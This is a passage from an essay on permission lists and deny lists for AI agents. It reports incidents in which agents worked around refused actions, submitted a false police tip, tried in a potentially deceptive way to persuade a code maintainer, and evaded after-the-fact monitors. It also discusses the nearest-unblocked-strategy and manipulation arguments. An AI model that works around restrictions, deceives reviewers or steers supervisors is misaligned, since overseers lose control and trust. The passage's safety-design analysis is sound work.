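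Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal impact. They are still a problem for permission lists, because an enforcement point that refuses a tool call stops only that call, and a persistent agent then looks for another permitted way to get the same result.

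Anthropic has acknowledged that alignment training is not yet enough by itself, and it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In one case in the October report, a deny list failed. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The prompt ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model came to a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip.

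Anthropic thinks Haiku was only producing example content, so it probably wasn't looking for a loophole. This was the ordinary problem Saltzer and Schroeder described, in which someone forgets to forbid something. Long before today's agents existed, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a capable agent makes the problem much worse because its search leads it to whatever its designers forgot to forbid. He called the result the "nearest unblocked strategy".

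In his example, programmers build an AI to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so they add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, so they penalise a list of known drugs. It thinks of inventing a new drug, then of paying people to administer heroin, then of advertising to get people to take heroin voluntarily. Each time the programmers block the best plan the AI has found, the next best is usually a similar plan that the new rule doesn't cover.

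Yudkowsky expects this pattern when an agent searches for actions by their consequences, has too many options for anyone to describe, and has designers who can't state exactly what they value. Accountants do something similar when a new tax rule closes one loophole and they find another close to it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the problem mostly counts against designs in which an AI maximises an explicit goal subject to improvised penalties, and that sensible people wouldn't build such a system anyway. However, a persistent agent with a task and a list of prohibitions looks a bit like such a system.

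Yudkowsky's argument is about deny lists, and a permission list avoids much of the problem he describes. With a deny list D, the agent chooses the best action outside D, and each new rule removes only a small part of that set. A permission list W limits it to the best action in W. A formulary would have stopped the AI at the first drug, because neither heroin nor a newly invented compound would be on it. But the agent still searches within W, and if W is large, it can find a close relative of the action that its operator wanted to prevent. For example, if the agent can't refund $80, the nearest unblocked strategy is to split the order.

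### Listing permitted changes instead of permitted actions

A clever agent can reach bad results through permitted actions, so one answer is to list the permitted results instead. The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed something like this in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). In his example, a robot has to move a box across a room, with a vase in its path. If the robot earns a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

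Turner's whitelist contains permitted changes to objects, such as a box moving from one place to another. The robot loses reward whenever an object changes in a way that isn't on the list, such as a vase breaking. The penalty is the same however the robot caused the change, so a clever new way of breaking the vase doesn't reduce it. The list also distinguishes the direction of a change, so it can allow a broken vase to be mended without allowing a whole one to be broken.

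At the shop, a similar list would include "customer receives up to $50 without approval". The split order would then count against the agent because the customer ends up with $80. But Turner's list works as a penalty inside the agent's goal, so the agent could still break the vase if the reward were high enough, whereas an enforcement point would block the action.

Turner thought the method would help in the short to medium term but doubted that it would work for much more capable systems. Commenters on *Worrying about the Vase* shared his doubt and raised several problems, the worst of which was "clinginess". If an agent loses reward for every unlisted change in the world, it has a reason to stop people from changing things too. Asked to cure cancer, it might cure the patients and then keep them in stasis, because healthy people would go on to make unlisted changes.

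Somebody would also have to list all of the many good consequences of useful tasks, such as longer lives after a cure. A related method lets the agent ask a person about a few changes outside its whitelist, much like the exception process for an ordinary permission list.

Turner's follow-up, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, tries to penalise the agent only for changes it is responsible for. At each step, the agent compares what would happen if it acted with what would happen if it stopped, and counts only the effects that depend on its acting and that really occur. The agent isn't penalised if a person decides to break the vase, even if it manipulated them into doing so, so it can avoid penalties by getting people to act for it. Turner suspected a basic trade-off, in which penalising the agent for what people do gives it a reason to control them, and not penalising it gives it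 a reason to use them.

Delayed effects are also difficult to whitelist. Suppose the robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it a few seconds later. Whether "vase moves onto belt" belongs on the whitelist depends on where the belt goes, and in a vase factory it may just lead to the next stage of production. Turner also worried that an intelligent agent could push very hard towards its goal using only permitted changes. So the capability argument still applies when the list covers results, unless the list describes every result that matters.

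### Words as actions

An agent that can only send text can still get a person to act. The support agent can't refund $80, but it can pass the case to a supervisor with a note saying the damage is beyond doubt, and the supervisor can pay. Both the note and the payment are permitted. A whitelist entry for free text can therefore lead to any action its readers can take. It is a bit like an entry for a code interpreter, except that people don't reliably do what the text tells them. A more persuasive model gets people to comply more often.

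Parisel's "effective autonomy" adds up the permissions of every agent that an agent can influence, and it applies equally well to people the agent can influence. On that worst-case view, an agent that writes to its supervisor also has the supervisor's permissions. This exaggerates the danger when the supervisor is careful, but probably not by much when the supervisor approves almost everything.

In the most serious sequence in AISI's exercise, the agent could propose code to the software project but couldn't accept it, so it tried to persuade the maintainer, who could. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained and potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically asked to. The attempt failed because the maintainer was careful. A member of the public who suspected the code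 also opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

A model's words can mislead automated reviewers as well. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on its earlier incidents. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and so nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

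An agent that prepares the case can influence a decision without lying, because it chooses which facts the supervisor sees. Doctronic's agent similarly gathers the information its reviewing doctors rely on. To limit this influence, the shop can show the supervisor its own order records and give the agent a form with fixed fields instead of a free-text note.

That works for refunds, but many agents, such as medical chatbots, exist to write freely to people, and a form would defeat their purpose.
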